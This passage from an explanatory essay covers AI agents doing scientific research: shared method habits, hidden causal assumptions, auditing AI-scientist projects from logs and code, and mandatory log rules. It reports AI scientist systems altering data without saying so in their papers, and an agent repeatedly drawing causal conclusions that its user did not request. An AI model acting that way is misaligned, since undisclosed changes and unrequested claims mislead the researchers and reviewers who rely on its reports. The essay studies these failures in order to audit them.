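When analysts disagree, readers can at least see that the answer depends on the analysts' choices. But agents built on the same model can agree only because they share a habit. In Gao and Xiao (2026), *When AI Analysts Disagree*, 150 Claude Code agents studied ten years of trading in a stock market fund. One question was whether trading volume had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. Sixty of the Claude agents counted shares, compared with 34 of 35 Codex agents. Researchers who relied on Codex would see almost no disagreement and could easily miss that the direction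 of the trend depends on how volume is measured.

All 150 Claude agents fitted a trend by ordinary regression, and none tried an approach that 58% of human teams had used on similar questions. Gao and Xiao's instructions may have encouraged this. None of the 20 Codex scripts that Perrett and colleagues collected used Bayesian additive regression trees, a method that has consistently done well on the kind of causal problem the scripts addressed.

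When researchers delegate a study to an agent, such habits can lead to a causal error that is hard to trace. Suppose an agent runs CausalPFN on the toy hormone data without the wealth column. With enough data, the model returns the same misleading 3.8-point reduction in heart disease as the raw comparison. The training prior assumes there is no hidden confounder, but the output doesn't include this assumption. If the agent doesn't state it, the paper will report that the therapy protects the heart. Other laboratories may then run the same tool on data from their own patients and appear to confirm the finding.

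Researchers have measured only parts of this chain.

| Link | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate depends on the tool's training prior | Measured | Bias towards the raw difference, and intervals that miss the true effect too often |
| The agent doesn't report the assumption | Inferred | AI scientist systems changed their data without saying so in the paper |
| Agents built on one model share methods | Measured | Codex agents nearly all counted shares |
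| Many laboratories publish the same causal error | Inferred | None directly |

If laboratories share a tool, combining their results will not remove its bias. In the simulated indomethacin study with 1,000 patients, averaging ten CausalPFN estimates would cut the standard deviation from 2.2 percentage points to 0.7, but the average would still be off by about 3.1 points, more than four times that standard deviation. Ten tools with unrelated biases would do better, because some of the errors would cancel.

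Without human guidance, agents at the Social Catalyst Lab wrote 651 papers estimating causal effects, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026). Agents may also make causal claims that nobody requested. *DiscoveryAgent* reports that an economist using the system for a descriptive study of home insurance repeatedly had to steer it away from causal conclusions.

### What the logs reveal

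Luo and colleagues tested whether an auditor could find the four failures in a finished project. For each failure, they assembled 200 projects, half of them flawed, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge them from either the paper alone or the paper, logs and code.

| Failure | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Flaws caught, paper alone | Flaws caught, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
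| Benchmark selection | 57.5 | 72.5 | 67 | 87 |
| Data leakage | 45.5 | 80.0 | 47 | 83 |
| Metric misuse | 49.0 | 73.5 | 42 | 76 |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5 | 70.0 | 32 | 67 |
| Overall | 51.4 | 74.0 | 47 | 78 |

The auditor did about as well as chance when it saw only the paper. Access to logs and code raised its overall F1 from 0.48 to 0.75. Luo and colleagues had planted some of the flaws by hand, particularly leakage and metric misuse, and these may be easier to find than natural ones.

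A newer auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much better on a narrower task. DiscoveryAgent's developers took 50 claims from one of its reports and altered 25 to make them false. With the system's research records, the auditor identified the false claims with an F1 of 0.965. With only the report, its F1 was 0.268, well below the 0.67 it would get by flagging every claim. It did worse with the records of two other systems, partly because the evidence was scattered. In one case, the report had left out a warning that the same data was used both to choose and to evaluate a model, and all three auditors missed the omission.

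People need help searching such records too. In a one-hour test by the same developers, four reviewers with the paper and code found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. Four others, who also had the records and an AI agent to search them, found an average of 3.5. The groups are tiny, but the first result suggests that publishing code achieves little if reviewers don't have time to read it.

### Mandatory logs and code

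Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require and audit complete logs and code for research by AI scientist systems. A reader needs the number of analyses to apply the Bonferroni correction, and in the drug example a log would show that there were 20.

False alarms would be a major drawback. Luo and colleagues' auditor wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects even with logs and code. If 100 of 1,000 submissions were flawed, it would catch about 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 others, and someone would have to check every flagged submission. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) reports that organizers of one reproduction project withdrew a claim that a paper's result was wrong because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. Logs also take space to store, and those from medical studies could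 contain patient records.

A scientist could also easily evade the requirement by running 20 agents separately and submitting only the log of the one with the best result. Bertran and colleagues address part of this problem by proposing that authors disclose their prompts and report the results of many reasonable analyses instead of one. If an agent uses a pretrained causal model, even a complete log would record only that the agent called it, so the model's developers would also have to publish the simulator used to pretrain it.

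Still, automated research could become easier to audit than human research, because software can save every attempt, whereas a human analyst's abandoned regressions often leave no record. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 papers on machine learning and kept the plans, code and logs, including those of weak and negative results. Researchers can also rerun an agent under altered conditions. Luo and colleagues could reverse the test scores and repeat the choice 200 times, which would be hard with a human scientist who remembers the first attempt.

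Agents can also help audit human work. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code of published social science papers. The three best agents' estimates had the same sign as the originals more than 85% of the time. But exact checks require the original code. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked Claude Code to reproduce 72 published coefficients, it matched less than 1% exactly without the code and all of them with it.

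Gao and Xiao had agents test how far the conclusions of ten published papers depended on choices of analysis. One agent listed the possible choices, another removed invalid ones before anyone had seen an estimate, and others ran and checked the analyses. The audits cost $28 to $96 per paper. All ten original results could be reproduced, but for two papers, none of the alternative analyses that the agents considered valid supported the published conclusion. Those papers may still be right, since experts may disagree about which alternatives are valid. The audit also can't test a choice that no agent thinks of, and agents built on the same model as the original analyst could overlook the same choices.
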